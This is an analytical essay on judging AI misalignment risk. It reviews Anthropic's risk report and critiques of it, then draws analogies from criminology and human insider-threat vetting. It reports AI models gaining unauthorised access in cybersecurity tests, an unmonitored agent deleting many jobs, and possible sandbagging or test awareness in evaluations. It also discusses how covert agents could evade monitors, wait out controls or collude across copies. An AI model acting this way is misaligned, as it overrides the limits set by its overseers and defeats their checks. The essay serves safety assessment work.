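Anthropic's first claim in August was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This claim isn't about any term in the formula. Anthropic's tests suggested that the models were poor at reasoning out of sight, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave.

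Most of the report's other claims depend on the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic thinks known misalignment does little harm because the models it has caught misbehaving seemed to be trying to finish a task, and because it has seen no evidence of anything more secretive. It thinks unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely because neither earlier models nor the alignment assessment showed any. It expects to limit the damage from harmful actions because it would notice them. In each case, Anthropic treats the absence of evidence as reassuring, which is reasonable only if the models can't hide the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

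A clean test result is weaker evidence that a model is aligned if the model is good at hiding misalignment. To use invented numbers, suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a model is severely and pervasively misaligned at 5%, and her tests never raise a false alarm. If the model is bad at hiding, so that the tests would detect the misalignment 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.26%. If it is good at hiding, and the tests would detect the misalignment only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

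The safeguards would also work less well against the model that is good at hiding. If they let through 10% of the harm from a clumsy model and 80% from a covert one, *U* is eight times higher for the covert model. Since *P* is also about 17 times higher, the risk is nearly 140 times higher.

Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the model lacks covert capabilities. The 5% chance that she is wrong still accounts for nearly 90% of the risk from pervasive misalignment. She would do better to spend another month testing for covert capabilities than refining her other estimates.

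As with the terrorism formula, multiplying the terms works only if each estimate takes the others into account. If someone estimates *P* and *U* separately, and assumes both times that the model can't hide much, both estimates will be reassuring for the same reason.

Two of the arguments depend less on covert capabilities. One is based on training incentives, and the other is that a misaligned model would have shown the same behaviour in training as in use. If both were strong, they could support a claim about motive even for a model that was very good at hiding its motives. Anthropic doesn't treat them as that strong. It calls unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" based on its training processes, and reaches "very unlikely" by also considering its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment.

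### From "very low" to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of several incidents in cybersecurity tests. In some of these incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic wrote the August report before it had reviewed the transcripts of another incident, which happened in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It later covered that incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

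Anthropic had good reason to raise the rating even if it couldn't say which of its claims was wrong. When models do something that an argument gave little reason to expect, the whole argument deserves somewhat less trust. But this means the final rating didn't come from the formula, because Anthropic worked through the terms and then published a more cautious rating than the one it had reached.

It is also hard to say how big a step this was, since the ratings don't correspond to any stated probabilities. In June, less than two months before "low" became the official rating, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the rating in the detailed section was "very low".

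### Mowshowitz's objections

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through the August argument claim by claim. He was pleased that Anthropic had disclosed so much, and he agreed that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities for now. But he had expected better arguments, and reading the report left him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He would have been inclined to call it medium.

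One of his objections is that the total risk could never have been "very low", whatever happened in the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

Mowshowitz mainly doubts the evidence on covert capabilities because it comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and sandbag. Anthropic also had some evidence from inside the models, which he found partly reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes points like these in several places in the report without changing its conclusions. The more cautious overall rating partly answers this complaint, because it allows for uncertainty that the separate claims leave out.

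He also questions the division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. A model that misbehaved only then would be a schemer, and could be more dangerous than one that misbehaved everywhere, because people would soon notice the second. Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, and accepts that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Its claim that the expected harm is low relies partly on the number of things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe, which is an argument about capability.

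Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice an attempt in time. For reversible harm, the company argues that a model would usually have to try several times, that many attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. Repetition does help the overseers. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, a model that tries 20 times has about an 88% chance of setting off at least one. If the model is covert enough to cut the chance per attempt to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 18%. Staff also have to recognise that an alarm is serious, and Mowshowitz suspects that the misbehaviour that matters may look much like the misbehaviour Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

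He points out that Anthropic had failed to notice that models in some of its cybersecurity tests could reach the open internet, until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly answers him. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. This makes a large number of missed incidents less likely, but a search run after an incident doesn't show that routine monitoring would have caught it.

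*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes another case from the report. An agent working outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the episode. The case complicates the arguments from both capability and motive, because the gap in monitoring let the agent act unseen and also left Anthropic unable to establish what it was trying to do.

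Anthropic's least confident claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz rejects even this, arguing that if Anthropic had failed to notice that a model was misaligned across most situations, it would have been so wrong about the model that there would be little reason to trust its other defences. He seems right that the two failures would tend to occur together. However, limits on access don't depend on understanding the model, so the claim would be stronger if it relied more on those limits and less on noticing misalignment.

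The list of eight routes is another weak point. Anthropic prepared for these routes, so its success in dealing with them is poor evidence that it could deal with one it hadn't thought of. Mowshowitz compares them to test questions that the company had already seen. He also thinks the list focuses too much on intentional harm, when a model pursuing another goal might do serious damage as a side effect.

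Finally, he expects capable models to change their behaviour abruptly once they are confident of succeeding, as in Carlsmith's account of power-seeking. He thinks this might happen well after they first had the ability. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities among the limitations of its report.

### Reviews and models since August

METR's October response to the August argument was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers working only from a report can check whether its claims support one another, but they can't easily check whether the models lack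 covert capabilities, which would require examining the models or the original test results.

The rating has stayed the same for newer models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in November that the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 was still "low".

One part of the evidence has become harder to interpret, though. In the August report, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. In the pilot, about 5% of the conversations from one automated audit had contained clear written signs of this awareness, and Anthropic saw little change in the model's behaviour when they appeared.

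Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to link Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures can't be compared directly with the 5% for Opus 4, because the internal measure can pick up awareness that the model never puts into words.

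A high figure doesn't necessarily mean the audit was misleading. A model might notice a test and only mention it, or it might drop a plan it would otherwise have carried out. According to cheema, the system card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that information, an outsider can't tell how strongly the model's good behaviour in the audit indicates good motives.

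## Whether offenders or circumstances explain crime

Anyone assessing an AI agent has to decide how much time to spend on the agent and how much on the place where it works. Criminologists, who have far more cases to study than AI researchers do, have argued for decades over a similar choice. Some explain crime by what is different about offenders, and others by what is different about the times and places where crimes happen.

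### Theories about circumstances

Routine activity theory, proposed by Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson in 1979, holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all in the same place at the same time. A guardian is anyone whose presence would discourage the crime, such as a neighbour or a shop assistant. The theory mostly assumes that there are motivated offenders and explains changes in crime by changes in targets and guardians. Cohen and Felson applied it to the steep rise in burglaries of American homes in the 1960s and 1970s. Burglary could rise without people becoming more willing to steal, because households were buying electronic goods light enough to carry off and more women were going out to work, which left more houses empty during the day.

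In Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish's rational choice perspective, an offender wants something ordinary, such as money, excitement or a way home, and weighs the risk and effort of getting it, often hastily and with poor information. Each crime has its own mix of skills, risks and rewards, which Clarke and Cornish call its choice-structuring properties. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) gives the example of brokers who can no longer profit from insider trading. They are unlikely to take up mugging, which demands different skills and carries different risks. Some might try another kind of fraud, and others might become law-abiding.

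Situational crime prevention puts these ideas into practice. It makes systematic, permanent changes to the surroundings so that a very specific crime becomes harder to commit or looks riskier to potential offenders. A company does much the same when it removes a coding agent's access to live servers.

### Theories about the person

Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi took the opposite approach in *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), tracing crime largely to one trait, low self-control. They thought that upbringing is the main influence on self-control, and that after about age 8 to 10 people rank roughly the same relative to one another, even if everyone's self-control improves.

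The evidence for a link between self-control and crime is good. Pratt and Cullen (2000), in *Empirical Status of Gottfredson and Hirschi's General Theory of Crime*, combined 21 studies of 49,727 people and found an effect above 0.20, which they judged large enough to rank low self-control among the strongest known correlates of crime. Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley (2017), in *It's Time*, pooled 99 later studies and found a stronger link. The average correlation with crime and other deviant behaviour was 0.415 in studies that took all their measurements at once and 0.345 in studies that followed people over time. Squared, these correlations mean that self-control accounts for about 17% and 12% of the variation in behaviour, which leaves more than four-fifths unexplained.

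Critics have called self-control theory circular. If researchers measure self-control by whether someone drinks heavily or drives recklessly, they are partly using misconduct to predict misconduct. Pratt and Cullen found much the same effect whether studies measured self-control through attitudes or behaviour, which partly answers the objection. Tests of AI propensity are open to a similar objection.

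Self-control is also different from motive. A person with little of it may want the same things as everyone else but be worse at resisting them. An assessor who applied the theory to AI would look for weak restraint as well as hostile goals.

### Joining the person and the setting

Per-Olof Wikström's situational action theory tries to unite the two traditions. It summarises the process in a short formula:

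*P* × *E* → *A*.

*P* is a person's propensity for crime, which depends on their morals and their self-control. *E* is their exposure to settings that encourage crime, and *A* is the act. The arrow stands for a process in which the person first sees crime as an option and then chooses it. The multiplication sign means that *P* and *E* interact, so the effect of the setting depends on the person. Using the sign doesn't commit Wikström to multiplying two scores, whereas Huang and colleagues do multiply their three factors for AI models.

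The theory also predicts when controls matter. Hardie and Rose (2025) explain in *What next for tests of the situational model of Situational Action Theory?* that when a person's morals and the setting both discourage a crime, the person probably never considers it, so there is nothing to control. If the setting encourages the crime but the person's morals oppose it, the outcome depends mainly on self-control. If the person's morals allow the crime but the setting discourages it, it depends mainly on deterrence. Close monitoring therefore makes the most difference to people whose morals allow the crime.

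To test the interaction, researchers need to know where people were when they offended, which most surveys don't record. Wikström, Mann and Hardie (2018), in *Young people's differential vulnerability to criminogenic exposure*, used data on 716 randomly chosen young people in Peterborough, England, from ages 13 to 17. Participants reported, hour by hour, where they were, who they were with, what they were doing and whether they committed a crime. A separate survey measured conditions in small areas of about 300 residents each. An hour counted as risky if a teenager was hanging around with friends, without adults, in a shopping area or in a neighbourhood where residents were unlikely to step in.

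Most of the predictive power came from propensity, but adding exposure improved the predictions substantially. Crime was most likely when a crime-prone teenager was in a risky setting, and the setting mattered more for teenagers who were more crime-prone. Wikström and colleagues also estimated that interventions that succeeded in lowering propensity would reduce crime much more than those that succeeded in lowering exposure.

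Other tests have mostly supported the theory, but less clearly. Hardie and Rose reviewed 37 tests published between 2016 and 2020 and found supportive results for many kinds of rule-breaking, but also frequent problems with measurement and design. In one Belgian study, provocation was more closely linked to the use of force among police officers with weaker moral objections to using force. But a study in Russia and Ukraine found that a neighbourhood's moral climate had more influence on people with *lower* propensity, and one in Bangladesh found no interaction. *Morality–Environment Interactions and Youth Crime*, by Xun, Roman and colleagues, found the predicted interaction among British teenagers but weaker and less consistent effects among Chinese teenagers.

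The Peterborough results support judging by the actor, but they describe differences among teenagers in one city, where some opportunity for petty crime was nearly always within reach. If everyone can steal, differences in who steals will mostly reflect differences between people. The results are therefore little help in predicting what would happen if stealing became much harder for everyone.

### When an opportunity disappears

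Two accidental experiments come closer to answering that. In both, a government changed people's surroundings for unrelated reasons and left their motives alone.

One case that interested criminologists was suicide in England and Wales, because the motive for suicide is usually so strong. Until the 1960s the public gas supply contained carbon monoxide, and gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963. The industry then moved to cheaper fuel that happened not to be poisonous. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides fell by about 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries.

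If people had switched methods, the total number of suicides would have stayed about the same. Going by the figures, gas deaths fell by nearly 2,300, while deaths by all other methods rose by fewer than 300. *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976) had earlier found that gas suicides fell in every age group and both sexes as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell.

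Some people probably switched methods. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, reanalysed the period and found that a rise in deaths by another method partly offset the fall in gas deaths among women and younger men. Figures given to the UK Parliament show that male deaths from domestic gas fell from 1,189 in 1964 to 100 in 1973, while all male suicides fell from 3,130 to 2,250. An increase in suicides by other methods thus offset about a fifth of the fall in gas deaths among men. The effect also looked smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, attribute this to a coincidental rise in other methods. They may be right, but such a rise looks much the same as switching in national totals.

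The other experiment concerned motorcycle theft in West Germany. The government made helmets compulsory on powerful motorcycles in 1976 and on less powerful ones in 1978, but with no penalty for riding without one. The theft rate didn't fall. In August 1980 the police began issuing on-the-spot fines, and by 1986 the rate was less than 40% of its 1980 level. A thief without a helmet now stood out, and few people carry a helmet in case they find a motorcycle to steal.

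Mayhew and colleagues looked for signs that the thieves had moved on to other vehicles.

| Thefts in West Germany | Change from 1980 to 1986 |
|---|---|
| Motorcycles | About 100,000 fewer |
| Cars | About 6,000 more |
| Bicycles | Well over 50,000 fewer |

Even if displaced motorcycle thieves had caused the whole increase in car theft, that increase would equal only 6% of the motorcycle thefts prevented. Car theft had also risen by a similar amount in the seven years before the fines. The bicycle figures are harder to interpret, because household insurers stopped covering bicycles around 1983 or 1984 and better locks came on the market.

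Figures from London give some support to the German result. Motorcycle thefts there fell by 24%, from 5,280 to 3,997, in the year after Britain's helmet law took effect in 1973.

Mayhew and colleagues point out that all other forms of theft in Germany rose by 21%, from 1.86 million to 2.26 million, so a general decline in stealing is unlikely to explain the fall. But an increase of 400,000 thefts is also big enough to hide a good deal of displacement into crimes they didn't examine separately. They looked for displacement only to cars and bicycles because other crimes seemed too different to attract the same people. That is plausible for people who steal to get a ride home, but less so for people who steal for money.

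They didn't expect the law to have much effect on people who stole motorcycles to sell or keep, because those thieves plan ahead and would bring a helmet. The law mainly stopped joyriders and people who had missed the last bus. Thieves still took about 50,000 motorcycles in 1986, and those who planned ahead may have taken a large share.

### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

The standard objection to situational prevention is that determined offenders who are blocked from one crime will only move to another, which is called displacement. But a measure may also reduce crime beyond the places or targets it protects, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

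In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures and concluded that displacement is the exception. The evaluations included 572 checks for displacement, because many covered several kinds of it or checked more than once. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down the results.

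| What might shift | Number of checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In 13 of the evaluations, the reviewers could compare how much crime moved to nearby places with how much was prevented. On average, less crime moved than was prevented, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

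These numbers probably understate displacement, because studies miss crimes when offenders move to another police force's area or switch to offences that victims seldom report. Researchers have also concentrated on movement from place to place, the subject of nearly half the checks. Only 31 checks looked at whether offenders waited for another time, and those had the highest rate of displacement, although the sample is small.

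Displacement can also cancel almost all of the benefit. Around 1970 Britain began requiring steering locks on new cars. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, new cars fell from 20.9% of all cars stolen in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but total car theft hardly changed because thieves took older cars instead. An old car without a lock suits a joyrider nearly as well as a new one. The locks seem to have eventually reduced theft for temporary use, presumably as unprotected cars left the roads.

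Offenders generally switch to another crime when it serves the same purpose without much more risk or effort, which fits the rational choice account. Career criminals and people paying for an addiction are more likely to switch than opportunists are, and offenders tend to stick to places and methods they know.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies involved AI, so they apply to agents only by analogy. The analogy is closest for agents that misbehave because a shortcut is available. An agent that bypasses a check to finish a job on time is more like the man who missed his bus than like a professional thief, and a modest obstacle might stop it.

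But an agent that can't take one shortcut still has to finish the job. If another shortcut is available, blocking the first may work no better than putting locks only on new cars. The company should therefore look for everything else the agent could use for the same purpose and protect it all at the same time. It can also give the agent an acceptable alternative, such as reporting that the task can't be done as specified, just as a night bus would give someone tempted to steal a motorcycle another way home.

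Before Germany introduced fines for riding without a helmet, presumably enough honest riders went bareheaded that a thief without a helmet attracted no attention. Similarly, a rule that every change needs approval won't expose a hostile agent if engineers and well-behaved agents skip the approval whenever they are busy. If the rule is enforced on everyone, a skipped approval becomes unusual enough to be worth investigating.

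The analogy is much weaker for a patient planner. A scheming agent would be like the thief who brings a helmet, whom the German law was unlikely to stop. It could also wait, and criminologists have studied temporal displacement less than any other kind. The gas figures show that removing an opportunity can prevent even a deeply motivated act, but Clarke and Mayhew explain this partly by people's reluctance to use methods they find difficult or repugnant, which an AI might not share. An AI also may not need to learn new skills before changing its methods, as a burglar might, because a general-purpose model already has a wide range of them.

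Diffusion of benefits may also apply poorly to AI. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute it to offenders being unsure how far the added risk extends and overestimating how much less rewarding crime has become. A burglar who hears about new patrols may avoid streets that the police never visit. An AI agent that can read the monitoring settings knows where it is unmonitored. Overseers could try to keep the agent uncertain by denying it access to those settings, but they would be unwise to rely on a benefit that depends on the agent being wrong.

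Guardians often work by threat, which may not deter every AI agent. A thief fears arrest because prison would interrupt his life. Overseers can shut an agent down or retrain it, but it isn't clear that every agent would mind, and one that expects its work to end with the current job may have little to lose. Safeguards that physically prevent an act don't depend on fear. The change in the gas supply threatened nobody, so at least in this respect it is a better model for AI safeguards than the helmet fines.

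Crime statistics also describe large numbers of different people, whereas a company may run many copies of one model. Suppose a third of would-be thieves are planners who will bring a helmet. Among 900 unrelated thieves, a helmet law stops about 600. Now suppose the thieves are 900 copies of one model, which has a one-in-three chance of being a planner. The law still stops 600 on average, but in any given case it stops either all of them or none. Real copies work on different jobs under different instructions, so they wouldn't all behave identically. Even so, a safeguard that would be very successful in crime prevention, because it stops two-thirds of offenders, could be intolerable if it had a one-in-three chance of failing against every copy at once.

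The same uniformity makes studying the actor more worthwhile. Criminologists can't learn much about the other 899 thieves by examining one, and a trait such as self-control only shifts the odds that someone will offend. An assessor who learns something reliable about one copy's motives has largely learned it about every copy. A developer can also retrain all the copies at once, so the large benefit that Wikström and colleagues predict from lowering propensity might be easier to get with AI than with teenagers, if anyone could confirm that the retraining had worked.

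## What screening and access limits achieve against human insiders

An AI agent inside a company is more like an employee than an outside thief, because it already has access. Intelligence agencies, banks and nuclear plants have long worried about employees who turn against them. They vet people, which is mainly a judgement about motive, and they limit what any one person can reach or do alone, which reduces opportunity.

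### How an employee becomes a threat

In the early 2000s, computer-security researchers began to analyse insiders using the detective's terms of motive, means and opportunity. Bradley Wood's 2000 model described a malicious insider by attributes that included access, knowledge, skills and motivation. In 2002 Eugene Schultz discussed a model in which an insider needs the capability, motive and opportunity to attack. He also proposed predicting attacks by combining warning signs, such as preparations, revealing mistakes and hostile remarks, in a weighted equation.

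These models describe an insider who is ready to attack, but they don't explain how an employee who passed vetting came to want to. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, tried to explain this as a critical path. It starts with predispositions that people bring to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. Stress makes these worse, and the employee begins to behave in worrying ways, perhaps picking fights or ignoring security rules. Managers overlook this or handle it badly, and eventually the employee plans and carries out a hostile act. Thomas Dolce, a civilian US Army employee who became a spy, said he did most of his spying in the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death.

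Managers can even create the motive. One company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages, and several years later he hacked the company. He said he did it because the security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him.

The evidence for the critical path comes mostly from known offenders. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of the insiders who gave a foreign government protected information had a bad experience at work beforehand, such as a poor review. In a study of attacks on computer systems, employers had already noticed worrying behaviour in 80% of the offenders.

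Such figures show how common a warning sign is among offenders. An employer wants to know how likely someone with the sign is to offend, which also depends on how common the sign is among everyone else. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a spy. If half of all loyal employees also had a bad experience at work, learning that an employee had one raises the chance that he is a spy only to about 1 in 540. If a tenth of them did, the chance rises to about 1 in 110. Studies of offenders rarely include the comparison group of loyal employees needed to tell which figure is closer.

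The studies also cover only people who got caught. Shaw and Sellers claim that normal, well-adjusted people don't commit hostile insider acts, but a well-adjusted spy who was never caught wouldn't appear in their data. They acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to do anything hostile.

### The polygraph and the base-rate problem

Some employers use polygraphs to try to detect disloyalty directly. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for screening staff this way and worked through an example that applies to any search for a rare kind of person.

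In the example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a random liar scores as more deceptive than a random truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The employer must decide how suspicious a result has to be to count as a fail.

| How the employer sets the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
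|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | About 1 in 200 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 1 in 20 |

The employer can investigate some 1,600 people to find eight spies, or investigate 41 and let eight spies carry on. The trouble is the base rate, meaning the share of spies among the people tested. If that share is *b*, and the test catches a share *s* of spies and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then the chance that someone who fails is a spy is

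*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the more sensitive setting, *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.16 and *b* is 0.001, so the chance that someone who fails is a spy is about 0.005. Failing makes someone about five times as likely to be a spy, but the chance was so small beforehand that it stays small. Now suppose a file goes missing and one of ten people must have taken it. With *b* at 0.1, the same test result means a 36% chance of guilt, which would be well worth following up.

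The screening programme would need a much more accurate test to work. If the test still caught 80% of spies, its false alarm rate would have to drop from 16% to about 0.08% before someone who failed had an even chance of being a spy.

Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than in the example. The National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory data. The studies used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening uses vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. People can also alter their bodily responses on purpose, and serious spies have the strongest reason to learn how.

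Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised agencies that use it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Repeating the polygraph would help if its errors were independent, since there would then be about 6 spies among the roughly 260 people who failed both times. But an honest employee who failed because tests make her nervous will probably fail again.

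The National Research Council thought polygraphs might still deter some people from spying and prompt others to confess. These benefits depend on employees believing that the machine works. Managers who believe it too may relax other precautions.

### What spies wanted, and when

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. The study comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre that has collected such cases for 30 years. The table shows the main motives, grouped by when the spying began.

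| Only or strongest motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Wanting to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |

These percentages are uncertain because researchers had to judge each spy's motives from public sources, and spies tend to describe their own motives generously after they are caught. In the most recent group, 45 of the 67 had more than one motive. Even a motive that looks simple can hide another. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, first did it for $50,000 to pay his debts, but later said the money mattered to him as proof that he was not a failure.

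Vetting at the time of hiring can find a motive only if the applicant already has it. Some applicants do. For example, Cuban intelligence may have recruited Ana Montes as a student in Madrid, before she became an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. But new recruits have hardly had time to develop disgruntlement, which Herbig defines as resentment that usually comes from treatment at work. Money troubles can also start after hiring. In the six months before they began spying, a third of the 209 spies reportedly had trouble with debt and about a tenth had marital problems.

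The records are incomplete, and many loyal employees have debts and unhappy marriages. The figures also don't show what share of the 209 meant to spy when they took the job. But they suggest that many spies were under pressures that a check at hiring could not have found, which is a good reason to keep checking people after they start.

Screening seems to play a small part in catching spies. Surveillance and tips made up roughly three-fifths of the known methods of detection in each period, while suspicious polygraph results appear only in a miscellaneous category. *How Spies Are Caught*, a guide on Military.com, attributes about half the arrests of people with security clearances to sources inside the foreign intelligence service. Three-quarters of the spies who began after 1990 passed on information. But agencies keep many of their methods secret, and a list of spies can't include the people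 whom vetting turned away or deterred from applying.

### How vetting and access rules fail

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations to help managers of nuclear sites. Some involve people who had been trustworthy for years. Leonid Smirnov was a long-serving employee at a Russian nuclear facility when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

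A loyal employee can become a threat if coerced. The vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage, forced the managers to help them, and stole £26 million. Vetting the managers could not have prevented this, and the two-manager requirement failed because the thieves coerced both.

Vetting also fails when nobody acts on what it finds. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009. All his official evaluations were positive. Removing him would have taken a long and awkward procedure, the army was short of people with his training, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each thought the other was watching his emails.

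Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of sabotage of computer systems in which 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The base-rate problem applies here too. The figure doesn't show how many harmless employees worried their colleagues as much, so it can't establish on its own that employers failed to act on clear warnings.

Limits on access have their own weaknesses. At one Russian nuclear institute, staff leaving the vault had to walk through two radiation detectors. Work in the next building set off the more sensitive one on Thursdays, so the institute switched it off on those days, and everyone who worked there knew this. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, a new alarm system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards grew tired of checking them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences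 to the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. They were outsiders, but an insider would have benefited from the same neglect.

Insiders are also well placed to learn how the safeguards work. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, could search the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. His job required access to counterintelligence files, so a rule limiting staff to the files they needed would still have left him with many of them.

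A guide to worst practices can't show how often vetting or access limits fail, because it leaves out the occasions when they worked. For example, a clerk who didn't steal a file because he couldn't open the cabinet is unlikely to appear in a case study. The cases do support Bunn and Sagan's recommendation to use several layers of protection, since each layer failed for a different reason.

Vetting and access limits together can protect most of an agency's archive even when either alone might protect none of it. Suppose that any of the 10 spies among the 10,000 employees could copy the whole archive. Catching eight of them would achieve little, because the other two could still take everything. Now suppose that each spy can reach only a tenth of the archive. If the agency catches none of them and each can reach a different tenth, they can still take everything between them. But if it catches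 eight, the remaining two can take at most a fifth.

Access limits also reduce the harm from carelessness, which screening for loyalty doesn't address. John Deutch, a director of the CIA, handled highly sensitive secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet.

### AI models as insiders

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that the US government should treat AI models in high-stakes jobs as insider risks. By their definition, an insider has authorised access and takes an action that can damage national security. They don't require malice, because official US definitions already cover harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly".

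AI models increasingly have insider access. They now run on the US military's classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil. The evidence that models take damaging actions comes mostly from experiments, including some that cast them as corporate insiders, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use. Most existing insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". An agency could therefore vet and monitor a junior analyst but have no such programme for a model that reads the same files.

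Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. This is a fair description of the damage. A secret is just as public whether an analyst or a model leaked it, and the same limits on access would have helped in both cases. One of their human examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco control over parts of its network. An AI agent that alone held the administrator passwords could do the same, on purpose or through a fault.

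Risk also depends on how likely the damage is and on what might prevent it, and people and models differ a lot in these respects. An agency can repeat a test on a model far more often than on an employee. It can also use a very sensitive test, because false alarms would take up engineers' time instead of putting some 1,600 loyal people under suspicion. But repeating a test removes only random errors, and a model that recognises the test may pass every time.

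Unlike the workforce in the polygraph example, ten thousand copies of a model are unlikely to include 10 traitors and 9,990 loyal workers, because copies tend to behave alike. The assessor doesn't have to pick out a few spies, but she also has no base rate to start from, because nobody knows what share of models like this one would turn against their overseers. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of insider crimes were conspiracies. A human conspirator risks exposure every time he approaches a colleague, but copies may find it easier to work together, because those that already shared a goal might not need persuading.

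The critical path is hard to apply to a model, which has no debts, marriage or career. Some situations make models more likely to misbehave, but saying that these work like stress in a person would be a guess. Worrying behaviour is the part of the path that applies best to models. Overseers can record everything an agent does, free of most of the privacy rules that Shaw and Sellers list among the obstacles for employers, but they would still need to know how often harmless agents behave in the same ways.

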